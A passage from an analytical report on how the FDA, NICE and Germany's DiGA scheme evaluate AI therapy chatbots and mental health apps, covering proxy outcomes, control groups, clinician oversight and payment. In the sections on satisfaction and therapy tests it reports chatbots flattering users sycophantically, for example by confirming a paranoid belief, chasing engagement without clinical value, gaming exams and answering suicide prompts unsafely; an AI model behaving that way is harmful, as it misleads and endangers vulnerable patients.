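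The FDA states on its pilot page, *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026), that it has not yet evaluated whether the selected devices are effective for their purposes in the pilot. Giese goes further, taking Limbic's selection to mean that the FDA found enough clinical evidence to put Unpacked on the market. A patient who hears that Unpacked is "in an FDA programme" could easily assume that the FDA has already evaluated its effectiveness.

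### Learning in use, and who bears the risk

Supporters of TEMPO argue that the ordinary route keeps useful software from patients. An interviewee in Healthcare Brew's *New year, new digital therapeutics pilot* (2026) said that FDA clearance is "just not built for software" and discourages companies from trying, and saw the pilot as a middle ground between clearance and an app store. That comparison is TEMPO's best defence, because if Limbic could not enter the pilot, it could offer a similar chatbot as a wellness product and the FDA would receive no outcome data.

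The pilot may also reach people whom trials tend to miss. Harper said in a statement that City AM published that older adults are under-represented among people who receive psychotherapy. A supervised AI therapist backed by modest evidence may be a reasonable choice for an 80-year-old who would otherwise get no treatment. Michelle Tarver, who heads the FDA's device centre, said in the FDA's announcement (2026) that the pilot would generate the real-world evidence needed to make sure these technologies benefit patients.

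One argument against this route is that patients who came for treatment are also helping to test the product. If Unpacked doesn't work, a woman with depression may spend months on it before her clinician tries something else. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) reports another criticism, that the companies largely define their own safety limits and decide which patients to exclude. The FDA considers each company's plan for reducing risk before it selects a device, but the public can see only the device's purpose and the list of exclusions.

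Much depends on how closely clinicians supervise the AI. Harper described ACCESS payment rates as "pretty low" and said AI lets Limbic support far more patients with the clinicians it has. This improves access but leaves each clinician less time per patient. The real-time alerts don't fully solve this, because the software has to recognise the danger first. If it doesn't, a clinician who reviews the session the next day may catch the danger too late.

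Limbic also has several roles that might be better kept apart. It makes the device, employs the clinicians who supervise it, earns more if patients improve, and collects the data it will use to seek authorisation. This doesn't imply bad faith, but it is a good reason for someone outside the company to check the results, including those of patients who stop taking the calls.

The FDA is trying out an idea it raised in its August 2026 discussion paper, that companies might do less before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards. NICE allows conditional use on a similar basis, but it publishes the evidence gaps and the normal time limit. The FDA discusses a timeline with each company, and its list of participants gives no deadlines.

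### Where states step in

States can restrict AI therapy even where the FDA has chosen not to act, because they decide who may practise as a therapist. Illinois did so in August 2025 with a law that allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for administrative and similar support, but may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients. The law applies whether or not a company claims to treat a disease, so it can cover some chatbots that the FDA's rules don't. However, it exempts self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy, which gives companies another reason to avoid making that claim.

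Fierce Healthcare reported that more states are introducing measures against autonomous AI therapy. These could also affect products in TEMPO, because the FDA's agreement not to enforce certain requirements covers only federal ones. At Unpacked, licensed clinicians supervise every patient, but the AI conducts the sessions, which could make the service unlawful in Illinois.

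## Outcomes and proxies compared, and whether the proxies predict recovery

NICE and the FDA have accepted very different kinds of evidence, depending mainly on what the software does and what its maker claims.

| Tool and function | Outcome required | Proxy accepted | Comparator | Proof due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleepio: treats insomnia (NICE, 2022) | Fewer insomnia symptoms, at no extra cost | Spending across whole GP practices | Standard care, waiting list, placebo or attention control | Before routine use |
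| Digital courses: treat depression or anxiety with a clinician's support (NICE, 2023) | Recovery, deterioration and relapse, compared with non-digital care | Early symptom results, clinician hours saved | Often a waiting list or none | Within three years |
| Limbic Access and Wysa Digital Referral Assistant: collect information (NICE, 2025) | None before use | Shorter assessments, more referrals | Other referral routes, not randomised, in the main Limbic studies | After a three-year evidence period |
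| reSET: treats addiction (FDA, 2017) | Abstinence | None | Usual treatment | Before sale |
| reSET-O: supports opioid treatment (FDA, 2018) | None | Time in treatment | Same care without the app | Before sale |
| EndeavorRx: treats inattention in ADHD (FDA, 2020) | None | Score on a computer test | Control game | Before sale |
| Rejoyn: treats depression (FDA, 2024) | Fewer symptoms, though the trial missed its primary endpoint | None | Sham app | Before sale |
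| Motivista: treats negative symptoms of schizophrenia (FDA, 2026) | Fewer symptoms | None | Educational app | Before sale |
| Generative AI therapists (FDA proposals, 2026) | Undecided | Possibly benchmarks and clinicians' ratings | Undecided | Possibly in part after sale |
| Unpacked: delivers CBT by phone (FDA pilot, 2026) | None before use | A "reasonable expectation" of benefit | None specified | When Limbic applies for authorisation |
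| Ash: offers wellness support | None | None | None | Never, unless its maker claims to treat a disorder |

Companies whose software treats patients have usually had to show a change in symptoms compared with a control group. For referral tools, evidence of shorter assessments and more referrals was initially enough. NICE let the NHS use the two chatbots for three years while the companies collect more evidence, and its decision after that may also rely on proxies. Wilkinson (2025), in *NHS to use AI-supported digital tools for accessing therapy services*, described that period as a time to find out whether the tools save staff time and improve clinical decisions.

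A proxy is useful if improving it also helps patients. Some proxies in the table meet that condition better than others, and each can miss certain kinds of harm.

### Symptom scores

A fall in a patient's PHQ-9 score is a kind of outcome, but it matters only if the patient feels or functions better. *How much change is enough?* (Kounali, Button and colleagues, 2022) followed 400 patients with recent depression from GP practices in Bristol, Liverpool and York. They filled in the PHQ-9 four times, two weeks apart, and each time reported whether they felt better, the same or worse.

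Among moderately ill patients, those who felt better had scores about 21% lower than two weeks earlier. Patients whose scores fell by more than about 1.7 points were more likely to report feeling better than feeling the same. NHS Talking Therapies requires a much larger fall, of six points, to count a change as reliable.

The match is looser for individuals. *Effective dose 50 method as the minimal clinically important difference* classified patients as improved or not by their change in PHQ-9 score, and this classification differed from the patients' own view in 28% of cases. These errors partly cancel out when scores are averaged over several hundred people, but they matter more when a clinician or chatbot uses one person's score to decide what to do next.

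It is also unclear how large a difference between two groups must be to be meaningful. Rejoyn's 1.58-point advantage over its sham on the PHQ-9 is close to Kounali's threshold, but, as with the MADRS, a threshold for one person may not apply to a difference between groups. In its *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* for Proliv Rx, a stimulation device for depression, the FDA cited a lack of consensus on what counts as a meaningful difference between groups on the Hamilton depression scale.

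People with mild symptoms may not notice a treatment that works. If an app cuts every user's symptom score by 20%, someone who starts at 15 improves by three points and will probably feel it. Someone who starts at 7 improves by only 1.4 points and probably won't. This is a problem for the FDA's advisers, who would consider a nonprescription depression chatbot only for mild cases. Those users have the least to gain from an effective chatbot, although they also face the least danger if it's bad.

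An improvement in symptoms does not necessarily mean an improvement in functioning. Kounali and colleagues asked patients about their "moods and feelings", not whether they had gone back to work. A man's PHQ-9 score could fall from 16 to 9 because he sleeps, eats and concentrates better, even if he is still off sick and avoiding his friends. In the Motivista trial, symptoms improved more with the app than with the control, but work and study improved about equally in both groups.

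Evidence shows that changes in PHQ-9 scores are linked to feeling better. A link to functioning is plausible but needs to be measured separately, which NHS Talking Therapies could do with the Work and Social Adjustment Scale scores it already collects.

A falling total score can also hide a serious symptom that is getting worse. Suppose a woman's answers on sleep, appetite and energy improve by seven points in all, while her answer on suicidal thoughts worsens from 1 to 3. Her total falls by five points, so she would count as a success in a trial that reports only average totals.

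### How much of the benefit survives a better control

*Identifying what works in mental health apps through meta-regression analyses* (Kraiss, Fiß and colleagues, 2026) examined 169 trials with 167 comparison groups. Waiting lists were the most common comparison, with 60 groups, while 23 groups received usual care and 20 received no intervention.

Stricter comparisons can make the measured benefit much smaller. *Public availability of evidence-based mental health apps* (Bell, Linardon and colleagues, 2026) pooled 96 studies of self-guided apps and separated passive controls, such as waiting lists, from active ones, such as other digital programmes, educational material or usual treatment. Two chatbot reviews also split their results by type of control: *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, on university students, and *The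 effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*.

The figures below are effect sizes, with the number of comparisons in brackets. Positive numbers favour the tool. The chatbot figures are for depression only.

| Tools | Against a passive control | Against an active control |
|---|---|---|
| Self-guided apps available to the public | 0.43 (38) | 0.01 (15) |
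| Other self-guided apps | 0.51 (30) | 0.38 (25) |
| Chatbots for students | 0.41 (3) | −0.17 (2) |
| AI chatbots that deliver CBT | 0.19 (3) | 0.53 (5, all self-help books) |

If PHQ-9 scores have a standard deviation of five points, an effect size of 0.43 is a difference of about two points, which many patients would notice, while an effect size of 0.01 is a difference of 0.05 points.

The average of 0.01 in the first row is surprising but uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.21 to 0.24, and a few results pull it down. In a trial with 4,052 participants, a sleep app did clearly worse than its control (−0.54). So did A-CHESS, an addiction app, against both of its comparison groups (−0.65 and −0.45). In most of the other active comparisons that Bell and colleagues list for available apps, the app did at least slightly better.

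The passive and active results also come mostly from different apps and different patients. Trials that include both kinds of control avoid this problem. Bell and colleagues list two, each testing an app that encourages depressed people to do more rewarding activities. Moodivate had an effect of 0.04 against the active control and 1.15 against the passive one, and ¡Aptívate! had effects of 0.08 and 0.36. The trials were small, with 52 and 42 participants, so neither is strong evidence alone, but in both the effect was larger against the passive control, as expected.

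Studies disagree on whether digital tools show larger effects when compared with inactive controls, such as waiting lists. In one review, CBT chatbots did better against books than against waiting lists, perhaps because the two sets of trials tested different chatbots on different people. The review found no significant effect on depression compared with conventional care. *Effectiveness of Digital Lifestyle Interventions on Depression, Anxiety, Stress, and Well-Being* found similar effects whichever control the researchers used. But an earlier meta-analysis of 176 app trials found larger effects with inactive controls, and The Mental Elf suggested a "digital placebo effect" as the reason.

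Depressive symptoms improve in people given sham apps. Hosono, Tsutsumi and colleagues (2026), in *Magnitude and Moderators of Depressive Symptom Improvement in Digital Placebo Arms*, looked only at the sham groups in 30 blinded trials. PHQ-9 scores in these groups improved by an average effect size of 0.44, with larger improvements in people with a diagnosed psychiatric disorder and in those with higher starting scores. Subtracting 0.44 from an app's advantage over a waiting list would be wrong, because the 0.44 includes recovery that would have happened without any app.

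A waiting list may also make the comparison group do worse than it otherwise would. *Effectiveness and Cost-Effectiveness of the Tankevirus and Grubl Mental Health Apps*, which describes a planned Norwegian trial, gives this as one reason for rejecting a waiting list. The researchers also thought participants would find it odd to wait for an app, since apps are not in limited supply.

Good sham apps are possible. In *Development of a Sham Smartphone App for Opioid Use Disorder*, all but one participant believed the sham was a real treatment, and participants' depression scores did not change significantly. A sham for a generative AI therapist will be harder to design. *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials* reports that controls in these chatbot trials are often "undermatched", for example when researchers compare a highly engaging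 chatbot with minimal educational material.

The average effect of chatbots is uncertain even before the trials are divided by type of control group. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* pooled 11 randomised trials with 2,220 participants and found an effect of 0.46, with a confidence interval from −0.10 to 1.02. By the review's estimate, the true effect in a new setting could range from moderate harm to a very large benefit.

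If much of an app's benefit comes from attention and hope, that may not matter for a patient who would otherwise get nothing, because the app provides both. Caroline Pearson of the Peterson Health Technology Institute, which evaluates digital health products for insurers and employers, told the FDA committee that digital tools help most among people who receive no other care. A waiting list is a reasonable comparison for these patients, but a poor one for NHS Talking Therapies, where the alternative is a therapist, or for a product whose maker attributes the benefit to a particular exercise.

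The evidence therefore shows that apps on average beat doing nothing, at least in the short term. There is often no evidence that a given app's active ingredient adds anything. Most trials are too small to detect rare harms, even with better controls.

### Shorter assessments and better information

A shorter assessment can relieve depression only indirectly, if the clinician uses the time saved to treat another patient or to give the same patient better care. Better information helps if it changes the treatment. NICE's *Committee discussion* divides the patient's route into presentation, referral, the start of the pathway, assessment and next steps. A referral chatbot is used at the second of these five steps, and recovery comes after the fifth.

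The time saving in Everyturn's services is fairly well supported, but the study that found it provides little evidence that the extra information improved recovery.

Information most plausibly helps patients by improving diagnosis. For this to happen, the chatbot has to be right when the clinician would have been wrong, and the clinician has to believe its answer. A chatbot that only confirms what the clinician already thought can be very accurate without benefiting patients.

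Earlier questionnaires probably make little difference to most patients. NHS Talking Therapies gives everyone the PHQ-9 at the assessment anyway, and the chatbot brings it forward by roughly two weeks. That could matter a great deal to someone in danger, provided a member of staff reads the answers the same day.

Taking the starting score from a referral chatbot might even distort the recovery rate. A woman might refer herself on a bad night with a PHQ-9 score of 12 and a GAD-7 score of 7, then score 9 and 6 at her assessment two weeks later. If the service uses the chatbot's scores as her starting point, she begins as a clinical case and could be counted as recovered even if treatment did nothing. If it uses the assessment scores, she doesn't count as a case and is left out of the calculation. Anyone comparing recovery rates before and after a chatbot is introduced should check that the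 service measured the starting score at the same point in both periods.

Better information could plausibly help patients recover, but the studies of Limbic Access do not establish that it does. Time saved is an even weaker proxy, because an assessment can be shortened by a failure, such as missing a suicide plan. A patient might deny suicidal thoughts on a web page but hint at them when a person asks twice, and a clinician who has already read "no" in the report may not ask twice. Neither the length of the assessment nor the number of completed questionnaires would reveal the mistake.

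### More referrals, the same number of therapists

Limbic's access study found that services using the chatbot received more referrals, particularly from minority groups. More referrals lead to more recoveries only if the services can treat the additional patients.

A hypothetical service receives 4,000 referrals a year and assesses everyone. It has enough clinicians to treat 2,000 of them, each course of treatment takes ten hours of a clinician's time, and half the patients treated recover. The service then adopts a chatbot, and referrals rise by 15%, to 4,600, but it hires no new staff. An assessment takes 41.6 minutes for chatbot users and 54.4 minutes for everyone else, as in Everyturn's services. Clinicians treat more patients if the total time spent on assessments falls, and fewer if it rises.

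| | Before | All referrals use the chatbot | A third use the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referrals | 4,000 | 4,600 | 4,600 |
| Hours spent on assessments | 3,627 | 3,189 | 3,844 |
| Patients treated | 2,000 | 2,044 | 1,978 |
| Patients who recover | 1,000 | 1,022 | 989 |

In the best case, a 15% rise in referrals produces 2% more recoveries. If only a third of people use the chatbot, the extra assessments take up more time than the shorter ones save, and slightly fewer patients recover than before. The service breaks even when the time saved equals the time needed for the 600 extra assessments:

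(600 × 54.4) ÷ (4,600 × 12.8) = 0.55

So at least 55% of referrals would have to come through the chatbot before the service could treat more people. The exact figure depends on my assumptions, which managers could check against their own service's numbers.

If the service gets money to expand in line with demand, it could treat 2,300 people, and 1,150 would recover. More referrals may help a manager argue for that money. Without it, the number of people who don't get treatment rises from 2,000 to more than 2,500, and some of them will have waited for weeks.

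The total also doesn't show who gets treated. If some of the 2,000 courses of treatment now go to Black and Asian patients who would never have phoned, access has become fairer even though the number of recoveries is the same. A service can measure this benefit by counting how many people in each group start and finish treatment. The risk is that people with milder problems, who find a chatbot easy to use, join the queue ahead of people who are more seriously ill.

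The evidence shows higher referrals, subject to the usual limits of an unrandomised comparison. More recoveries are plausible where services have spare capacity, but the evidence doesn't support expecting them elsewhere.

Referral counts also exclude anyone the chatbot wrongly turns away. NICE recommends the two chatbots for people aged 16 and over, and Limbic Access checks age and location before it takes a referral. Someone who mistypes a postcode could be directed elsewhere and give up. Finding such errors would require reviewing a sample of the people turned away and contacting those who had agreed to be contacted.

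### Use and satisfaction

People have to use a treatment app to benefit from it. *Association between user engagement and clinical outcomes in smartphone apps* (Linardon, Torous and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which as few as 3% of users still opened popular mental health apps after 30 days. But heavy use doesn't by itself show that an app is helping.

Linardon and colleagues used 28 trials of apps for depression and anxiety to test whether people who engaged more with the apps improved more. The trials measured engagement in more than 40 ways, including days of use, sessions and completed exercises. Thirteen trials had enough data to pool, and the correlation between engagement and improvement was 0.16, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It dropped to 0.11 when the researchers assumed a correlation of zero for seven trials that had reported only a "non-significant"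 result.

A correlation of 0.16 means that engagement accounts for less than 3% of the variation in how much people improve. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 55% of the more engaged half of users would improve more than the typical user, compared with about 45% of the less engaged half. The correlation was slightly stronger for completed activities (0.19), which makes sense if doing the exercises matters more than opening the app.

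The weak link between engagement and recovery may not be causal. People who start to feel better may find it easier to keep using the app, and people with more energy or free time may both use it more and recover faster. Some users stop because they are well. Engagement has been shown to predict benefit, but only weakly, so using it to compare two products would be close to guessing.

Time in treatment is a better proxy for recovery with reSET-O than with an AI chatbot, because patients who stay in treatment with reSET-O usually keep taking buprenorphine. Continued use of a chatbot doesn't involve a comparable medicine.

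Heavy use can also be harmful, so a company that measures success by minutes of use could count harmed patients as successes. Bradley Karlin of ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, told the FDA committee that generative AI tools risk promoting engagement without clinical value. Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist, described patients who wanted more human contact but formed relationships with AI tools that worked against that aim.

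Satisfaction has a similar flaw. The mostly positive comments on Limbic's referral chatbot came only from people who had finished the referral. With generative AI, sycophancy may also inflate satisfaction. Becker warned the committee about this tendency of language models to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. A chatbot that confirms a man's belief that his colleagues are plotting against him may get a better rating than one that gently questions it. The referral studies don't show that satisfaction predicts recovery, though satisfaction is still useful for finding out why people leave.

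### Therapy tests for chatbots

Developers can test a chatbot's knowledge with exam questions, its conduct with simulated patients, and its technique by asking clinicians to score transcripts. These tests are quicker than a trial, and the FDA may accept them as part of the evidence.

Exam results are the weakest of the three, partly because treating a depressed patient doesn't involve picking the one correct answer from four options. Becker told the committee that language models have outperformed physicians on licensing exams, but also that they fail to recognise when a question is impossible and answer it with high confidence. He cited research suggesting that high scores often reflect skill at taking tests.

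Simulated patients come closer to the task. In *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression*, Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues (2026) used artificial users and clinical experts to assess how well a chatbot based on GPT-4o delivered behavioural activation, a therapy that helps people return to rewarding activities. Such a study can reveal that a chatbot skips a step or suggests something unsuitable, but it can't measure recovery because artificial users have no depression to recover from.

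Limbic's trial comparing its AI with human therapists used real participants, but it measured the quality of single sessions rather than symptoms. The AI's high ratings make it more plausible that the tool helps people, but they don't show that it does.

Benchmark results are most convincing when a chatbot fails. If it gives a simulated suicidal user a method of self-harm, no further trial is needed to show a problem. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Texas at Austin told the committee that general-purpose models had responded unsafely to prompts about delusions and suicide. Passing such a test is weaker evidence of safety, because the test covers only the dangers its designers thought of. It would not detect, for example, that a patient had become more isolated over three months of apparently excellent conversations.

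There is so far no evidence that models that score better on therapy tests help patients more. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning patients to chatbots with different scores and comparing their recovery. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) used a similar design in a pilot, *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, which assigned 185 adults to a purpose-built therapy chatbot, to ChatGPT or to assessments alone. With about 62 people in each group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, which would be a large difference between two fluent chatbots. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of Rejoyn's advantage over its sham, a trial would need roughly 400 people in each group.

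## How wider use is justified, and whether the promised evidence arrives

Health authorities often let a tool spread before anyone knows whether it helps patients recover. They give five main reasons: many people get no treatment, patients can choose other care, a clinician still makes the decisions, the software is cheap, and use in practice will produce the missing evidence. Germany has relied on the last reason since 2020, so its record shows how much of that evidence arrives.

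### The case for starting early

At the FDA's November 2025 committee meeting, Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association based her argument on unmet need. According to the FDA's summary, she described high demand, limited access to evidence-based care and a lasting staff shortage. She said remote appointments had spread quickly during the pandemic but could not meet the need.

The strongest form of this argument is that waiting also does harm. If a trial takes three years, people who could have benefited go without help for that long. Many won't wait for the trial anyway. MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) cites research in which 37% of adults had used an AI chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing.

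A large number of users doesn't show that any of them got better, and an ineffective tool can delay treatment that works. Supporters can reply that even a modest benefit is better than nothing. That argument is fair when people have no prospect of seeing a therapist, but less convincing when the tool is a referral chatbot, which doesn't add any therapists.

NICE also justified wider use on the grounds of choice. Wilkinson reported that it recommended the two AI referral chatbots as an option for people who prefer digital tools to routes such as a GP referral. People who dislike typing to a chatbot can still phone.

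A phone line can stay open and still get worse, for instance if a service reassigns its reception staff once most referrals arrive online. Managers could guard against this by publishing how long callers wait and how many hang up. Keeping other routes open also does not help a person who chooses the chatbot and gets a bad result.

One argument for wider use is that it can provide evidence about the many patients who will eventually use a product but are left out of trials. Michelle Tarver of the FDA made this argument for TEMPO, the pilot that includes Limbic's AI therapist. The usual objection is that data from routine use lack a comparison group. A conditional scheme can answer that objection only if companies have to run proper studies and regulators act on the results.

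### NHS policy in 2025 and 2026

NICE proposed NHS funding for the two referral chatbots in April 2025, although it said there was limited evidence that they might improve outcomes and workflow.

National policy has since become more ambitious. In July 2026 the NHS announced "a major rollout of new artificial intelligence tools" to speed up care and cut waiting times, according to *NHS to use AI for faster care delivery* (Aldane). One will direct NHS App users to a GP, a pharmacy or an emergency department. It should reach 200,000 people in its first year, but health leaders have questioned the evidence for it, according to *NHS App gets AI triage in GBP 10bn tech overhaul* (Stan, 2026). The tool is for general triage, so it offers little evidence of how well AI works in mental health.

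On 23 November 2026 the MHRA and NICE launched a testing programme specifically for AI in mental health. Companies will work with regulators, clinicians and people who have experienced mental illness to find out how to evaluate these products. NICE will use a separate unit for this, so the work won't affect its current assessments. The MHRA hopes the programme will help promising technologies "reach people sooner". In support, its announcement cites the 37% figure, which measures demand, and makes only tentative claims about benefits.

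Two days later the charity Centre for Mental Health published a more cautious briefing, *Digital and AI tools in mental health care*. It found an established evidence base for tools that support human contact without replacing it. But the tools it described respond to a need "already identified by a support worker or clinician", and patients usually use a referral chatbot before they see either. The charity also warned against drifting into a system that is "digital by default", and called for urgent research on smartphone apps and general-purpose chatbots. The government has not yet published its cross-government mental health strategy.

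### What "low risk" assumes

Referral chatbots in the NHS and treatments in the FDA's TEMPO pilot both rely on a clinician's involvement to catch the software's mistakes. That involvement is a reasonable safeguard if the clinician reads the software's output, has enough time and information to question it, and is willing to overrule it.

Suppose 50 in every 1,000 chatbot reports contain a serious error. Five of these errors will influence treatment if clinicians catch 90% of them, and 25 will if clinicians catch half. For the two chatbots that NICE recommended, neither the rate of serious errors nor the share that clinicians catch is known.

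Experiments in other fields of medicine give reason to doubt that clinicians catch nearly all of an AI system's errors. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were about 82% and 45%.

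Jabbour and colleagues (2023) found a smaller effect among 457 American hospital clinicians, who diagnosed written cases of acute breathing failure. Their accuracy was 73% without help and fell by about 11 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. Explanations of the model's predictions did not reliably prevent this drop.

Unlike these clinicians, a therapist can ask the patient. But the chatbot saves time largely because therapists stop asking questions that the patient has already answered. If they repeat every question as a check, they lose most of the 12.8 minutes saved per assessment. A service could keep some of the saving by accepting routine details from the chatbot and always asking about suicide, psychosis and past trauma in person. It should then measure the time saved under those rules.

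Supervision also depends on staffing, because a company can truthfully advertise clinical oversight even if each clinician has only a minute or two per patient. At the FDA meeting, a committee member asked how to stop companies from meeting a "human in the loop" requirement with too few staff. Chase Chick of Gray Sky AI, whose app brings in a licensed counsellor when a user may be at risk, replied that regulations must require enough licensed professionals for the number of users.

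### What payers count as value

A referral chatbot costs a few pounds per referral. The cost of a digital treatment is harder to judge because it depends on how the buyer pays.

The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), a non-profit, bases its evaluations for American insurers and employers on published studies and information from companies. PHTI (2025) judges effectiveness by changes in scores on questionnaires such as the PHQ-9 and GAD-7, considering the smallest difference that matters clinically. It then estimates the effect on spending.

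In May 2025 PHTI reported that virtual programmes for depression and anxiety reduced symptoms at least as well as other standard treatments, such as therapy or medication. The programmes lowered net healthcare spending for individual users, but some raised total costs for employers and insurers. The most widely adopted programmes added $25.6 million a year, while some others could save a few million, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Virtual depression and anxiety programs prove effective but costs vary wildly*.

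A programme can save money on each user and still cost more than it saves if the buyer also pays for people who never use it. Suppose an insurer pays $1 a month for each of 100,000 members, or $1.2 million a year. If 2,000 members use the programme and each needs $300 less care, the insurer saves $600,000, half of what it paid. Paying only for active users would avoid this, but it would give the seller a reason to sign up people who don't need the programme.

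The programmes PHTI assessed ranged from self-guided exercises to services that include psychotherapy and medication. A good average result could be due in large part to human clinicians, so the findings don't settle the case for AI therapists.

American insurers can also use FDA authorisation as a first test for coverage. Since January 2025, Medicare has been able to pay clinicians for supplying mental health devices in the category the FDA created for reSET. A company still has to persuade other insurers one at a time, as Pear found before its bankruptcy.

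### Germany's provisional listings

Germany has gone further than England or the US in paying for apps while companies collect evidence. Doctors and psychotherapists can prescribe health apps known as DiGA (*digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen*), and patients can request one from their insurer. Public health insurers, which cover most Germans, must pay for every app on an official list.

The Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices (BfArM) decides which apps to list. If a company can already prove that its app has a benefit, BfArM lists the app permanently. If it can't, BfArM may list a lower-risk app provisionally for 12 months and extend this to 24. Apps that still lack proof should then come off the list.

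The latest official figures come from GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), the national association of the public insurers. They run to the end of 2025 and don't report apps that use AI separately. Their mental health category includes apps for smoking, chronic pain and mild cognitive problems.

| Apps listed since 2020 | Mental health | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent from the start | 10 | 4 |
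| Permanent after a provisional listing | 18 | 16 |
| Removed | 3 | 13 |
| Still provisional | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 35 | 39 |

Of the 21 mental health apps whose provisional listing has ended, 18 (86%) gained permanent listing, compared with 55% of apps for other conditions. BfArM had probably filtered out many weak products before this stage. More than 200 companies had applied by December 2024, when the list contained 56 apps, according to a draft regulation from Germany's health ministry.

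Fourteen of the 18 mental health apps took longer than the standard 12 months to provide proof, and 11 of those took 24 months or more. Selfapy's courses for binge eating and bulimia were the quickest, at seven months.

The three removed products were MindDoc and Selfapy's courses for panic and for chronic pain. GKV-Spitzenverband attributes all 16 removals across the scheme to a lack of proven benefit. McKinsey (2025) reports that companies had requested four of the first ten removals. A company might request removal because its trial failed or because it had run out of money to finish one.

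### What the German trials found

Companies have submitted randomised trials for every app permanently listed under the scheme, according to the *DiGA-Report 2025* (2026) from the app makers' association, Spitzenverband Digitale Gesundheitsversorgung. German law also lets an app qualify by improving how patients manage their illness, without a direct medical benefit, but few companies have used this option.

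The quality of the trials is a bigger problem. Sippli, Deckert and colleagues (2025), in *Healthcare effects and evidence robustness of reimbursable digital health applications in Germany*, reviewed 23 approval studies, 13 of which focused on mental health. All 23 reported significant medium to large effects. But the reviewers found a high risk of bias in how 21 of them measured outcomes and in how 15 handled missing data.

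Dropout averaged 21.7% in the app groups and 11.8% in the control groups. If people who felt no better were more likely to leave, the remaining app users would look healthier than the full group.

Zapp, Mielitz and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Assessing the Quality of Evidence Regarding Permanently Listed Digital Health Applications (DiGAs)*, that many evaluations were small, relied on patients' own reports and used passive control groups. Patients who know they have received the app may rate their symptoms more favourably. The main outcomes for mental health apps are usually questionnaires, so this could help explain why these apps have passed so often. A better explanation may be that online CBT has a longer research record than most app-based treatments.

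The depression results are encouraging within those limits. *Efficacy of prescription-eligible digital health applications for depression and generalized anxiety disorder* pooled 17 results and found an average effect size of 0.49 in favour of the apps. Twelve of the 17 came from one product, Deprexis. About a fifth of participants were also having psychotherapy and nearly a third were taking psychiatric medication, so the apps may not account for the whole effect. For generalised anxiety there were only two results, and the estimate was too imprecise to show whether the apps helped.

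An effect of 0.49 is close to the 0.43 that Bell and colleagues found for publicly available apps against passive controls, but their estimate against active controls was almost zero. The German evidence therefore makes it likely that depression apps work better than waiting, but it doesn't show how much each app's particular exercises contribute.

### The price of waiting for proof

A German company can set its own price for the first year, even if its app has only a provisional listing. After that, a negotiated price applies. For the 24 mental health apps that have a negotiated price, the average price fell from about €517 to €226, usually for 90 days' use. Apps whose main function uses AI are exempt from the scheme's price ceilings.

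If the trial runs late, insurers keep paying the company's price and later reclaim the amount above the negotiated rate. They can't reclaim anything for the first year, even if the app fails. The three removed mental health apps cost them €0.84 million in that first year, and all 16 removed apps cost about €7.5 million, less than 2% of the €401 million that insurers have spent on DiGA. Companies' high first-year prices cost insurers much more, an estimated €56 million above the negotiated rate.

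Nine app makers had declared insolvency by the end of 2025, so insurers may never recover some of the money they are owed. GKV-Spitzenverband wants the government to abolish provisional listing and apply negotiated prices from the first day. BVMed, which represents medical device companies, called the insurers' conclusions one-sided and pointed to requirements it considers partly opaque or very demanding. The insurers have an obvious interest in paying less, but applying negotiated prices earlier would reduce the waste without ending early access.

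Even proven apps may be poor value. *Cost-effectiveness analysis of mHealth applications for depression in Germany* modelled what would happen if half of patients could use a depression app alongside standard care. Over five years, the average patient gained 0.02 QALYs at an extra cost of about €1,536:

€1,536 ÷ 0.02 = €76,800 per QALY

This is well above what NICE normally accepts, although a small change in the assumed benefit or price would alter the result considerably.

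### The FDA's record after sale

The FDA has two main ways to require a study after a device goes on sale. It can make the study a condition of premarket approval, or it can order surveillance of certain moderate-risk and high-risk devices, including those it expects many children to use. The digital treatments for psychiatric disorders reached the market through De Novo or 510(k), so the first power did not apply. The second could apply to a product such as EndeavorRx.

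The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, examined both kinds of study in 2015. The FDA had ordered 313 studies as a condition of approval since 2007, of which about 20% were complete and 72% were still under way. Many were recent, and most of those in progress were on schedule. Of the 392 surveillance studies it had ordered since 2008, only about 2% were complete and 88% were inactive, for reasons such as the company no longer selling the device.

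These figures are old and mostly concern physical devices such as heart valves and hip implants. They still show that when a regulator orders a study, the results may not arrive in time to help doctors decide whether to use the product.

Generative AI tools are harder to study because a company may change the model during the study. At the FDA's committee meeting, Diana Zuckerman doubted that an understaffed agency could keep up with frequently changing products. Two speakers from MIT, Dr Celi and Mr Hilel, wanted companies to give independent researchers a way to test each model, including with simulated crises. Rebecca Haigler and Morgan Bailie of Healthsperien proposed a national registry of long-term outcomes. Independent testing would help find unsafe replies, and a registry could reveal rare harms, but proving benefit would still require a comparison group.

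### Why tools are hard to withdraw

The German migraine app sinCephalea shows how long a withdrawal can take. BfArM listed it provisionally in October 2022 and removed it after 24 months because it concluded that the company had not shown a benefit. The company went to court, an emergency order put the app back on the list, and insurers continued to pay the full price of €690. In February 2025 the company entered insolvency proceedings, leaving possible refund claims of more than €10 million. The app was permanently removed only in January 2026, after another court decision.

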